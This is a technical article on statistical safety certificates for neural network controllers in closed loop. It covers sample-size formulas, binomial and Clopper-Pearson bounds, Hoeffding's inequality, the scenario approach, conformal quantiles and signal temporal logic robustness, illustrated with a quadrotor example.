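# Probabilistic certificates for neural network controllers in closed loop

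## What a probabilistic certificate claims about a neural controller

A neural controller, or policy, is a neural network that takes in measurements of a physical system, such as a drone, a car or a chemical reactor, and returns a command for its motors or valves, many times a second for as long as the system runs. Engineers train these networks by trial and error in a simulator, or train them to copy a slower controller that already works. Either way, the trained network has a great many fitted numbers, and engineers can rarely prove that the system it controls will stay within its limits. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, call this problem intractable in general for nonlinear systems under uncertainty.

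A probabilistic certificate bounds how often a controlled system will break a requirement, which is weaker than proving that it never will. Engineers draw test conditions at random, run the system once under each, and compute a bound from the results. For instance, they might conclude with 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs drawn this way will break the requirement. Control engineers were testing controllers with random draws by the late 1980s, and since 2018 they have applied the same kind of statistics to neural networks.

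### One flight of a quadrotor

Take a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that has to fly to a waypoint and hover there without leaving its flight space. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained a policy for this task in simulation and then flew it in an indoor cage. Twelve numbers describe the drone at any moment: its position, its attitude (tilt and heading), and the rates at which both change. The policy maps those twelve numbers to four rotor thrusts, 50 times a second. The thrusts move the drone, and the drone's new state is the policy's next input. Policy and drone together make up the closed loop:

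x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, π is the policy, f is the physics over one fiftieth of a second, and w(t) includes everything the policy does not control at that step, such as a gust, sensor noise or a rotor that delivers slightly less thrust than commanded. Karg and colleagues assume no formula for f, only a simulator that can compute the next state and that they can run many times.

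Once the starting state, the physical parameters (such as the drone's mass) and the whole sequence w(0), w(1), and so on up to the last step are fixed, the simulator produces the same flight every time. A scenario is one random draw of all these quantities, and a rollout is the finite trajectory it produces. Where the controller cannot measure the full state, Karg and colleagues also include the error in its initial estimate in the scenario.

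The specification is the requirement that a rollout meets or breaks. At every step, Curcio and colleagues limit the quadrotor's position to 4 m either side of the origin horizontally and 2.5 m vertically, its speed to 5 m/s along each axis, its roll and pitch to 1.5 radians, and its rotation to 2 radians per second. They also require a minimum total reward over the run, as a proxy for reaching the waypoint and staying there. Other researchers write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about signals over time, which lets them compute whether a rollout passed and by what margin.

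Each scenario now leads to a pass or a fail, and the quantity of interest is the violation probability:

V(π) = Pr[ a scenario drawn from D gives a rollout that breaks the specification ]

where D is a stated distribution over scenarios. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give the general definition, for any design and any uncertainty with a known probability law. They add that the exact value is usually out of reach, because computing it means integrating over all the failing scenarios, and those rarely form a convenient shape. For a ten-second flight with noise on twelve measured quantities and four thrusts, the integral would have about 8,000 dimensions. Sampling avoids it: draw scenarios from D, run them and count.

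### Why there are two probabilities

A certificate for the quadrotor has the form

with confidence at least 1 − δ: V(π) ≤ ε

The violation level ε bounds how often the drone will fail in future flights. With ε = 1%, at most one new scenario in a hundred, on average, makes the drone break its specification. The confidence parameter δ concerns the test that produced this bound. The test scenarios were also random, so a bad policy can pass by luck. Suppose the drone fails in 2% of scenarios. A test of 100 rollouts will still show no failures about 13% of the time, and anyone who took that result as proof of a failure rate of at most 1% would be wrong. With 300 rollouts, the chance of seeing no failures drops to about 0.2%. The engineer sets δ as the highest acceptable probability that the test produces a false bound.

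The 99% describes the test procedure, which would certify a policy worse than ε with probability at most 1%. δ is not the probability that this particular drone is unsafe, because V(π) for a finished policy is a fixed, unknown number that either lies below ε or does not. When the same samples are also used to build the object under test, the violation probability itself varies from draw to draw. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) treats this case for mathematical safety proofs learned from sampled trajectories.

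Curcio and colleagues set both ε and δ to 1%. That is comfortable for δ but less so for ε, since a drone could fail on about ten of a thousand flights without contradicting the certificate.

### Why the test unit is a whole rollout

Sampling states and checking that the network returns a sensible thrust for each takes less computation, but it isn't enough, because a flight is several hundred such decisions in a row, each made in a state that the earlier ones produced. If the network returns a bad command in one state out of a thousand, and the mistakes are independent, about 39% of 500-step flights contain at least one. That figure overstates the danger because many single mistakes are harmless, but the assumption of independence understates it. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how errors usually build on each other in policies that learn from an expert's demonstrations.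 A small error moves the robot into a state that the expert rarely visited, where the network has had little training, so another error becomes more likely.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies networks that copy an expert from recorded data alone. It constructs control problems in which both the system and the expert are smooth and stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. It proves that even on these problems, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in execution that are exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its errors on the expert's own states. The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart using the recorded data, so any learner that copies the expert well on that data must destabilise one of them. In the paper's simulation of such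 a system, sending no command did worse than the trained networks at first but eventually did better than all of them.

These are worst cases for a learner that does not know the dynamics and cannot practise. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that the problem eases when the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough, or when the policy commits to several actions at a time. The theorem therefore does not imply that a typical drone policy drifts off, but it does mean that a small per-state error does not guarantee a small error over the flight. For this reason, the paper separates the error on the expert's states from the error along the learner's own trajectory.

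ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Its designers proposed replacing a very large lookup table with 45 small neural networks. Verification researchers spent years proving input-output properties of these networks, for example that they always advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed the networks in closed loop with the aircraft's motion. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) also argues that input-output checks are not enough, and adds a random model of the aircraft's motion to the analysis.

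A per-state check can support a claim about the closed loop if the control design tolerates the network's errors. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) trained a network to copy a model predictive controller (MPC), which repeatedly solves an optimisation over a short future horizon and applies the first action. They had designed the MPC to tolerate any input error up to a fixed size, so a network that stays within that tolerance inherits the MPC's stability and constraint satisfaction. They checked the tolerance along whole test runs rather than at scattered states. A run counted as a success only if the network stayed within tolerance at every state the closed loop visited, from the start until it reached a small region that a simple backup controller can handle.

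### What a certificate has to declare

The bound means little without the terms on which someone obtained it. For the quadrotor these are:

- The distribution of scenarios. Curcio and colleagues draw starting states uniformly from an ellipsoid in the twelve-dimensional state space, their operating region. For the more robust of their two policies, training added random noise of 5% to the observations and of 1% of the physical limits to the thrusts. The draws must also be independent of one another.
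- The horizon. A certificate for ten seconds does not cover the eleventh. Nor can an engineer simply lay several ten-second certificates end to end, because the drone's state after ten seconds does not follow the distribution of starting states.
- The specification, with its numbers. The simulated limits of 4 m either side of the origin describe a space 8 m across, and the real cage measured 4 × 4 × 2.5 m, so a rollout can pass in simulation on a path that would have hit the net.
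- Whether the rollouts ran in a simulator or on hardware. If they ran in a simulator, ε bounds the failure rate of simulated flights, and the step to the real drone needs other evidence.
- ε and δ.

A certificate does not guarantee safety from any particular starting state. The permitted 1% of failures may be scattered across the operating region or concentrated in one corner from which the drone crashes every time. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) shows that when the test draws starting states and parameters uniformly, ε caps the weighted volume of those that could lead to unsafe behaviour. The bound does not identify where that volume lies.

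The certificate also doesn't cover adversaries, because it assumes that the gusts are random. Someone who can choose the gusts can pick the failing scenarios, however rare, so the 1% bound offers no protection.

The same goes for a change of distribution. Stengel and Ryan's *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems* estimates how often a textbook system with one uncertain parameter goes unstable under two sets of controller gains. With a bell-shaped distribution for the parameter, the estimates were 48% and 33%. With the same controllers and the parameter spread evenly over an interval one standard deviation either side of the same mean, they were 27% and 1%. Bai, Tempo and Fu's *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* addresses which distribution is reasonable to use and gives a worst-case argument for the uniform one, which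 helps when the engineer knows only the range of a parameter. If the real wind is distributed differently from the simulated wind, only a weaker bound holds. When no scenario is more than k times as likely in the field as it was in the test, the violation probability in the field is at most kε.

### From random tests of controllers to certified networks

In a paper presented in 1989, Stengel and Ryan already posed the question in its modern form, "How likely is the closed-loop system to fail". Their method drew parameters at random and counted unstable cases. Ray and Stengel, in *A monte carlo approach to the analysis of control system robustness*, applied it to a controller for a flexible robot arm. The early work lacked δ. Stengel and Ryan list the link between small samples and confidence levels as work still to do, and they judged sample size by comparison with a grid. By that measure,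 a problem with ten uncertain parameters needs over ten billion evaluations to match a grid with ten values per parameter, and 10,000 evaluations match a grid with fewer than three values per parameter.

Tempo and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, gave explicit sample sizes, far smaller than the classical ones, for an accuracy and a confidence chosen in advance. As Karg and colleagues stress, the number of rollouts needed to validate a given controller does not grow with the dimension of the problem, so the 8,000 dimensions of a quadrotor flight are no obstacle.

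Hertneck and colleagues brought this reasoning to neural networks in 2018, using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed average strays from the true one. They note that their approach resembles the 1997 result. Their certificate, for a simulated chemical reactor, gave 99% confidence that at least 99% of random starting states lead to stable behaviour within the constraints. Only the starting state was random, with no gusts or sensor noise. Later teams extended the scheme to harder control problems. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review, describes a 2020 study whose network ran 200 times faster than the original controller and worked well in practice, but had trouble passing the Hoeffding test at high probability levels.

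By the early 2020s researchers wanted more than a count of passes and fails. Karg and colleagues allowed the result of a rollout to be any number, such as the largest constraint violation, and let the engineer discard a few of the worst runs, which required more samples. Akella and colleagues scored each rollout by its robustness, a number that is positive when the run is satisfactory and can be computed using STL. They then bounded the value-at-risk of the result, which is the level that a random loss exceeds with at most a chosen probability. They took their statistics from the scenario approach, a method for optimising under randomly sampled constraints.

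Sampling is now one of several standard options. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes checking a learned safety function by sampling starting states from the region that the function marks as safe. It also covers reachability analysis, which computes an outer bound on everything the closed loop can do. Some work tries to do without ε. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) derives conditions under which a network that imitates a robust MPC keeps that controller's guarantees with probability one, but the result relies on assumptions about how smoothly the MPC's commands vary from state to state.

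Different kinds of evidence on sampled certificates support different conclusions. Theorems establish what follows from a given number of independent rollouts. Simulation studies apply those theorems to finished policies, including networks that imitate a model predictive controller, while other studies train and certify the policy in the same loop. Tests on physical robots provide evidence about the gap between the simulator and the machine. Comparisons with exhaustive verification, which covers every state and disturbance in a given set, help show what random sampling misses.

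## Theorems that turn counted failures into a bound

Suppose the quadrotor's policy has been trained and is now fixed. The engineer draws N new scenarios independently from D, simulates each one and counts the failures. Each run fails with the same unknown probability, V(π), so the count follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and V(π). The engineer wants an upper limit on V(π) from N and the count.

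### When every rollout passes

The simplest rule is to issue the certificate "V ≤ ε" only if all N rollouts pass. A policy whose V is above ε passes all of them with probability (1 − V)^N, which is smaller than (1 − ε)^N. The rule therefore lets a bad policy through with probability below (1 − ε)^N, and the certificate carries a confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Setting (1 − ε)^N equal to δ and solving for N gives

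N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the right-hand side is 13.8155 / 0.01005 = 1,374.6, so the engineer needs 1,375 clean rollouts. With ε = δ = 0.01, the values Curcio and colleagues chose for their drone, 459 are enough.

For small ε the formula is close to N = ln(1/δ)/ε. Halving ε therefore doubles the number of rollouts, while reducing δ from 1% to one in a million only triples it. In a simulator there is seldom a good reason to settle for a δ of 1%. A small ε is harder to reach, since a violation level of one in a million, with δ also at one in a million, takes 13.8 million rollouts without a failure.

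The rule also often rejects good policies. A policy that fails in 0.1% of scenarios, a tenth of the 1% limit, completes 1,375 rollouts without a failure only about 25% of the time.

### When some rollouts fail

To give good policies a fair chance, the engineer can decide beforehand to tolerate up to m failures. A policy with V = ε produces m or fewer failures in N rollouts with probability

B(N, ε, m) = Σ (from i = 0 to m) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i)

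where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i rollouts fail. This sum is the lower tail of the binomial distribution. It shrinks as the failure rate rises, so any policy worse than ε passes with an even smaller probability, and the certificate is sound if B(N, ε, m) ≤ δ. With m = 0 the sum is just (1 − ε)^N, the rule for clean tests.

For ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ and three tolerated failures, the smallest sufficient N is 2,126. That is 751 more rollouts than the zero-failure test needs, but the policy with a 0.1% failure rate now passes about 83% of the time. Alamo and colleagues warn against requiring zero failures when no available design can meet the specification in every scenario, because such a test may never accept any design.

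They also give a formula that saves solving the sum numerically:

N ≥ (1/ε) (m + ln(1/δ) + √(2m ln(1/δ)))

The proof multiplies each term of the tail by a power of some number a ≥ 1, which never makes the term smaller. It then extends the sum to all N + 1 terms so that the binomial theorem applies, which gives B(N, ε, m) ≤ a^m (ε/a + 1 − ε)^N. A suitable choice of a gives the formula. The formula is somewhat conservative, requiring 2,593 rollouts instead of 2,126 for the case above.

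An engineer often has a fixed number of rollouts and wants the best bound that the results support. The standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson limit, from 1934. After k failures in N rollouts, the limit is the value of ε at which B(N, ε, k) equals δ. The limit is below the true violation probability V only when k is so low that the probability of k or fewer failures is less than δ. Counts that low have a total probability of at most δ, so the limit is below V with probability at most δ.

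The limit equals the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, so statistical software can compute it in one call. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses it in an acceptance test for policies that a vendor delivers as a black box. One of the paper's policies, which drives a simulated four-legged robot, failed in 81 of 10,000 runs, for a limit of 1.04%. The same policy never broke the safety rule, so the limit for safety violations alone was 0.04%. The paper uses Clopper-Pearson instead of the textbook interval based on the normal distribution because the normal approximation gives false assurance when the failure rate is near zero. After ten rollouts without a violation, for example, the normal interval has zero width and would certify a violation probability of exactly 0.

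The table applies the limit to some possible outcomes of a test on the quadrotor.

| Rollouts | Failures seen | Certified ε, with δ = 1% | Certified ε, with δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 459 | 0 | 1.00% | 2.97% |
| 1,375 | 0 | 0.33% | 1.00% |
| 1,375 | 1 | 0.48% | 1.21% |
| 1,375 | 3 | 0.73% | 1.54% |
| 1,375 | 10 | 1.46% | 2.48% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.69% | 0.92% |

A single failure in 1,375 rollouts raises the certified level at the stricter δ only from 1.00% to 1.21%. In the last row, a drone that fails in one run out of 200 can still get a 1% certificate at δ = 10⁻⁶ if it is tested over 10,000 runs. The larger test narrows the gap between the observed failure rate (0.5%) and the certified one (0.92%).

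All of this assumes that the engineer chose N before seeing any results. Adding rollouts until the bound is good enough, as the validation procedure of Hertneck and colleagues does when a test falls short, amounts to repeated attempts, so δ no longer has its plain meaning. The policy must also stay fixed. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026), for example, applies the same binomial inversion to simulated runs of a motion planner's output and states the result for one fixed candidate plan.

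### What Hoeffding's inequality buys for its price

For N independent rollouts with an observed failure rate V̂, the inequality that Hertneck and colleagues relied on reads

Pr[ |V̂ − V| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²). A margin t of 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶ require 72,544 rollouts, more than fifty times the 1,375 required by the zero-failure test.

The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for every possible V, including V = 0.5, where the count fluctuates most. A policy that fails 1% of the time produces counts with about a twenty-fifth of that variance, but the margin is no smaller. It shrinks like 1/√N, while the bound from a test with no failures shrinks like 1/N.

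Hertneck and colleagues ran 34,980 trajectories, of which 99.87% succeeded. The Hoeffding margin at 99% confidence was 0.87 percentage points, just small enough to certify a 99% success rate. With about 45 failures in those runs, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure probability is about 0.18% at the same confidence, less than a fifth of the 1% they reported. To certify only the 1% level at that confidence, 838 runs with at most two failures would have been enough, and a controller as good as theirs would pass that test about 90% of the time.

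With 72,500 rollouts, Hoeffding's inequality lets the engineer promise, before running any of them, that the observed failure rate will lie within one percentage point of the true rate, whatever the true rate is. That suits someone who wants to report how often a mediocre policy fails, or to compare two policies. But for counts of passes and fails, Clopper-Pearson also gives limits on both sides, and its margin is never wider at the same confidence level. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) gives a two-line proof. Let p be the Clopper-Pearson upper limit and a its distance above the observed rate. By definition, a policy with failure rate p would produce a count this low in N rollouts with probability exactly δ. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality caps that same probability at exp(−2Na²). So δ ≤ exp(−2Na²), which rearranges to a ≤ √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), and the right-hand side is Hoeffding's margin.

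The main advantage of Hoeffding's inequality is that it can bound the average of any bounded quantity, such as the mean tracking error or the mean reward per flight, which a count of failures cannot do. However, the engineer must know the quantity's range in advance, and the margin between the sample mean and the bound grows in proportion to that range. GS and colleagues tested a policy that steers a simulated robot to a goal. Its mean reward over 10,000 runs was 26.45, but the certified lower bound on the mean was −273.54. This margin of 300 points corresponds to an assumed reward range of about 20,000 points, which is vastly wider than the differences between their policies, so the bound is valid but almost uninformative about performance.

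### Bounding a score by discarding the worst runs

Counting failures throws information away. A flight that drifts one centimetre past the quadrotor's 4 m limit and a flight that ends on the floor both add one to the count. The engineer can instead give each rollout a score, for example the furthest distance that the drone goes past the limit at any step, with a negative value if it stays inside. Now sort the N scores from worst to best. The theorem of Karg and colleagues, for a single policy, is that with confidence 1 − δ at most a fraction ε of future rollouts will score worse than the r-th worst score in the test, as long as

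B(N, ε, r − 1) ≤ δ

Statisticians call the r-th worst value an order statistic, and the proof adds one step to the counting argument. Let γ be the score that exactly a fraction ε of all possible flights exceed. The r-th worst test score can fall below γ only if at most r − 1 of the N test flights exceed γ. The number of test flights that exceed γ is binomial with parameters N and ε, so the probability that at most r − 1 do is B(N, ε, r − 1). When flights can have equal scores, the probability of a false bound can only get smaller.

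With r = 1 and 1,375 rollouts, the engineer can claim with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that at most 1% of flights will go further out than the worst one in the test. A single extreme flight can make that claim useless, because it alone sets the level. With 2,126 rollouts, the engineer can discard the three worst flights and set the level by the fourth worst, with the same guarantee.

A pass/fail test is a special case. If the r-th worst score is zero or below, at most r − 1 rollouts broke the limit, and the theorem gives the same certificate as the binomial tail. Scores are more useful when more rollouts fail than planned. Suppose five flights leave the permitted area and the plan allowed for three. The pass/fail test then gives no certificate at the planned ε. With scores, the engineer can still certify at that ε that, say, at most 1% of flights go more than 20 cm past the limit, and can judge whether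 the cage has 20 cm to spare. Karg and colleagues make the same point about binary scores with r = 1, where one bad trajectory decides the whole result.

Besides the largest violation, Karg and colleagues suggest the average violation and the average running cost as scores. The theorem bounds how often a run's score will be bad without requiring the score's range in advance, whereas Hoeffding's inequality bounds the mean score and does require the range.

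### Testing several policies on the same scenarios

Engineers usually have several candidate controllers. Karg and colleagues had four networks for steering a towing kite, which differed in a safety margin, and wanted to test them all and keep the best. If each test has a probability δ of producing a false bound, an engineer who chooses a network after seeing the results has a higher risk than δ of relying on a false bound, since any of the four tests could have gone wrong.

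The remedy is the union bound. The probability that at least one of M statements is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is false. If every policy meets the condition with δ/M in place of δ, the sum is at most δ, and all M certificates hold together with confidence 1 − δ. The engineer may then choose whichever policy looks best. This does not require the tests to be independent of one another, so all M policies can fly the same N scenarios, which saves a great deal when scenarios are expensive to obtain. The formula of Alamo and colleagues becomes

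N ≥ (1/ε) (r − 1 + ln(M/δ) + √(2(r − 1) ln(M/δ)))

Karg and colleagues set ε = 0.02, δ = 10⁻⁶ and r = 4, and for M = 4 the formula gives N = 1,388. A single controller would have needed 1,297 rollouts, so the three extra candidates add 91. N grows slowly with M because M enters through a logarithm, and a thousand candidates would need only 1,744 rollouts. Solving the binomial sum numerically for four controllers lowers N to 1,138.

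GS and colleagues apply the same correction to noise levels. They test each policy under nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise with an overall δ of 10%, so they compute each limit with δ = 10%/9. They correct separately for each policy. A buyer who wants to compare four policies under all nine conditions and choose the best would have to divide the 10% by 36. For 10,000 runs without a failure, this raises the limit only from 0.045% to 0.059%.

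### The scenario program for one variable

Some of the literature reaches the same numbers through optimisation. The scenario approach deals with problems that have infinitely many constraints, one for each possible value of an uncertain quantity. It draws N of these constraints at random, finds the best solution that satisfies them, and bounds the solution's violation probability, which is the probability that it violates a new random constraint. The main theorem states that if the problem is convex, has d decision variables and always has a unique solution, the violation probability exceeds ε with probability at most B(N, ε, d − 1).

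Akella and colleagues apply it to the smallest possible problem. They look for the lowest number ζ that is at least as large as every sampled score:

minimise ζ, subject to ζ ≥ x₁, ζ ≥ x₂, …, ζ ≥ x_N

The answer is the largest sample. There is one decision variable, so d = 1 and B(N, ε, 0) = (1 − ε)^N. With confidence at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N, at most a fraction ε of future scores will exceed the sample maximum. This is the order-statistic bound with r = 1. If the score is 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail, it is also the bound for a test with no failures. The optimisation does not strengthen the bound, but it connects the certificate to a larger theory in which the engineer also chooses a design.

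Akella and colleagues checked the bound on distributions whose true quantiles they could estimate separately. They ran 30 trials of 5,000 samples for each of twelve combinations of distribution and risk level, and the sample maximum was at or above the true quantile in all 360 trials. The bound was loose, because 5,000 samples are many more than are needed to use the maximum as a bound at the risk levels such as ε = 1%. For a standard normal variable at that ε, the true quantile is about 2.33, and even the lowest of the 30 bounds was 0.78 above it. With ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶, an engineer with 5,000 samples could discard the 19 largest and obtain a much tighter bound.

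### Why the size of the system drops out

These formulas don't contain the dimension of the state or the size of the network. A rollout may involve thousands of random numbers and millions of multiplications, but the theorems use only its final pass or fail, or its score. The number of failures in N independent runs is binomial whether the system is a pendulum or a fleet of drones. The theorems also don't need a formula for D, as long as the engineer can sample from it.

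This is true only because the policy does not depend on the test scenarios. Each run therefore has the same failure probability V, and the chance of no failures in N runs is (1 − V)^N. If the engineer had also trained on the 1,375 test scenarios, a large network might have learned to handle those flights and few others. A test with no failures would then be close to certain, whatever V was.

Unless the network is fixed before the test data are drawn, the bound depends on the size of the policy. In the scenario theorem, each additional decision variable loosens the bound as much as one more tolerated failure. The theorem also needs convexity, which neural network training lacks. Alamo and colleagues avoid the need for convexity when the family of designs is finite. They apply the union bound to every member, so the guarantee holds for whichever one the engineer chooses, even if the choice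 is based on the test data. For neural networks, this requires too many rollouts. Hertneck and colleagues' network has only 2,757 weights, but if each is stored in 32 bits, the number of possible networks has a natural logarithm of about 61,000. The union bound over all of them requires 6.1 million failure-free rollouts at ε = δ = 1%, compared with 459 if the network is fixed first.

Independence between the runs matters as much. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before every run and draw a new starting state and new noise. A thousand flights that share one draw of the wind are much closer to one test of that wind than to a thousand, so the binomial formula would badly overstate the evidence they provide.

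Each rollout still takes longer with a more detailed simulator or a bigger network, so 1,375 rollouts may take seconds for one system and weeks for another.

### Conformal quantiles and high-confidence certificates

Conformal prediction, a widely used method for attaching a percentage to the outputs of a learned model, works with the same sorted scores, and its percentage is easy to mistake for a certificate. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) proves that the conformal threshold is the solution of the one-variable scenario program after removing a set number of the largest scores, but the two methods attach different probabilities to it. The usual conformal guarantee averages over the draw of both the test rollouts and the new one. It therefore controls the mean success rate across many repetitions of the test, as *Conformal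 Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, but does not bound how far a single test can stray from that mean. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that follows a planned path past obstacles under a neural controller. All 1,000 rollouts succeeded, so every score was zero. The conformal rule picks the score with rank 0.999 × 1,001, rounded up to 1,000, and from this they certified that a future run will succeed at "99.9% confidence". That figure is correct as an average over repeated tests, but the true success rate varies with the test rollouts drawn. For n rollouts and a threshold at rank k, *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows that it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Here that is Beta(1000, 1), which puts the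 success rate below 99.9% with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that when scores tie, as they all do here, the Beta law is a lower bound on the success rate, so 37% is the worst case. High-confidence versions of the conformal guarantee exist, and *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) traces one, based on Hoeffding's inequality, to a 2012 result by Vovk. From the same 1,000 rollouts, the zero-failure bound certifies a violation level of 0.46% with δ = 1%. To certify 0.1% at that δ, Xu and colleagues would have needed 4,603 rollouts without a failure.

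## Theorems for signal temporal logic: bounding how well a specification is met

For a single limit, such as the quadrotor's 4 m boundary, the furthest distance past the limit can serve as the score. Most specifications have several parts. The drone may have to always avoid an obstacle and also reach a goal before a deadline, and one number has to cover both. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses such a specification as a formula, and fixed rules compute a number, called the robustness, from the formula and a rollout.

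### The language and its score

The basic unit of STL is a predicate, a statement about the state at one moment that has the form h(x) ≥ 0. "At least 0.5 m from the obstacle" is the predicate with h(x) = d_obs − 0.5, where d_obs is the drone's distance from the obstacle in metres. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, build formulas from predicates with the following grammar, to which they add an operator that looks into the past:

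φ ::= true | μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

A formula is the constant "true", a predicate μ, or built from smaller formulas using "not" (¬), "and" (∧) or "until" (U). The formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ requires φ₂ to hold at some moment between a and b seconds from now, and φ₁ to hold until then. Other operators are abbreviations. F[a,b] φ, read "eventually", stands for true U[a,b] φ, so φ must hold at least once in the window. G[a,b] φ, read "always", stands for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, so φ must hold throughout the window.

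The robustness ρ(φ, t) of a rollout at time t follows the structure of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same window |
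| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the maximum, over t″ in the window, of the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t″) and the minimum of ρ(φ₁, t′) for t′ between t and t″ |

"Always" takes the minimum score over time because a single violation breaks the requirement, and "eventually" takes the maximum because the formula only has to hold once. For "φ₁ until φ₂", each time at which φ₂ could hold is scored by the lower of φ₂'s score at that time and φ₁'s lowest score up to then, and the result is the maximum of these scores.

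A rollout with positive robustness satisfies the formula, and one with negative robustness violates it. If the robustness is zero, the rollout may do either, so an engineer should require a strictly positive value.

### One flight scored by hand

Suppose the quadrotor has to fly 4 m along a corridor with a thin pole halfway, and reach the goal within four seconds:

φ = G[0,5](d_obs ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,4](d_goal ≤ 0.3)

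The table shows an invented five-second flight, sampled once a second, with the pole at (2, 0) and the goal at (4, 0).

| Time (s) | Position (m) | d_obs − 0.5 | 0.3 − d_goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.50 | −3.70 |
| 1 | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.67 | −2.76 |
| 2 | (2.0, 0.9) | 0.40 | −1.89 |
| 3 | (3.0, 0.6) | 0.67 | −0.87 |
| 4 | (3.9, 0.1) | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 5 | (4.0, 0) | 1.50 | 0.30 |

The "always" part has a robustness of 0.40 m, the minimum of the third column. The "eventually" part has a robustness of 0.16 m, the maximum of the fourth column up to four seconds. Because "and" joins the two parts, the overall robustness is the smaller value, 0.16 m, and the flight meets the specification.

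With a deadline of three seconds, the score drops to −0.87, because the drone was still 1.17 m from the goal's centre at that point. With a deadline of five seconds, it rises to 0.30. No flight can score higher under this formula, however far it stays from the pole, because the goal's radius is 0.3 m and the drone can't be further inside it than that.

This flight also has robustness 0.16 under the formula (d_obs ≥ 0.5) U[0,4] (d_goal ≤ 0.3). If the drone instead reached the goal at four seconds and then drifted back into the pole, it would break the "always" formula but meet the "until" formula, which applies the obstacle requirement only until the drone reaches the goal.

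If the drone flies straight between samples taken once per second, it passes the pole at 0.86 m rather than 0.90 m, so the true clearance is 4 cm less than the table shows. At 50 samples a second the error is small, but a certificate computed from sampled rollouts still covers only the sampled moments.

Lindemann and colleagues use a nested formula for a delivery robot. The robot has to stay out of two areas throughout, reach region A between times 1 and 2, and reach region B within one more time unit. They score six paths. One cuts through a forbidden area and gets −0.15, one only just clears it and gets 0.01, and the other four each get 0.25.

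The physical meaning of the robustness value depends on the predicates. Lindemann and colleagues score a predicate by the distance from the current state to the nearest state where its truth value flips. Under this definition, a robustness of 0.16 m guarantees that any other path within 0.16 m of this one at every moment also meets the formula. The quadrotor's predicates are already distances in metres, so the two definitions agree here. If h were another function, such as the square of a distance, the robustness would still have the right sign but would not be a distance.

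Even with distances, robustness can understate the real margin. "Fly above 1 m or below 2 m" is true at every height, so no disturbance can violate it, yet at 1.5 m the rules give a robustness of only 0.5. Lindemann and colleagues show that the computed value never exceeds the true distance to a violation, so any error is conservative.

### The smallest sampled robustness as a lower bound

A scenario fixes the whole rollout and therefore its robustness. When the scenario is random, the robustness is a random variable, R, with an unknown distribution. Lindemann and colleagues prove that R is well defined for any system that moves in discrete time steps, as a simulator does, whereas continuous time requires extra conditions on the formula and the signals. Their example is a capacitor that starts at 5 V and must be below 1 V from two seconds on. Only the circuit's resistance is random. In 100,000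 simulated discharges, about 90% kept a margin of at least 0.38 V.

Akella and colleagues take the loss to be −R, which is large when a run goes badly, and bound its value-at-risk:

VaR_ε(−R) = the smallest ζ such that −R ≤ ζ with probability at least 1 − ε

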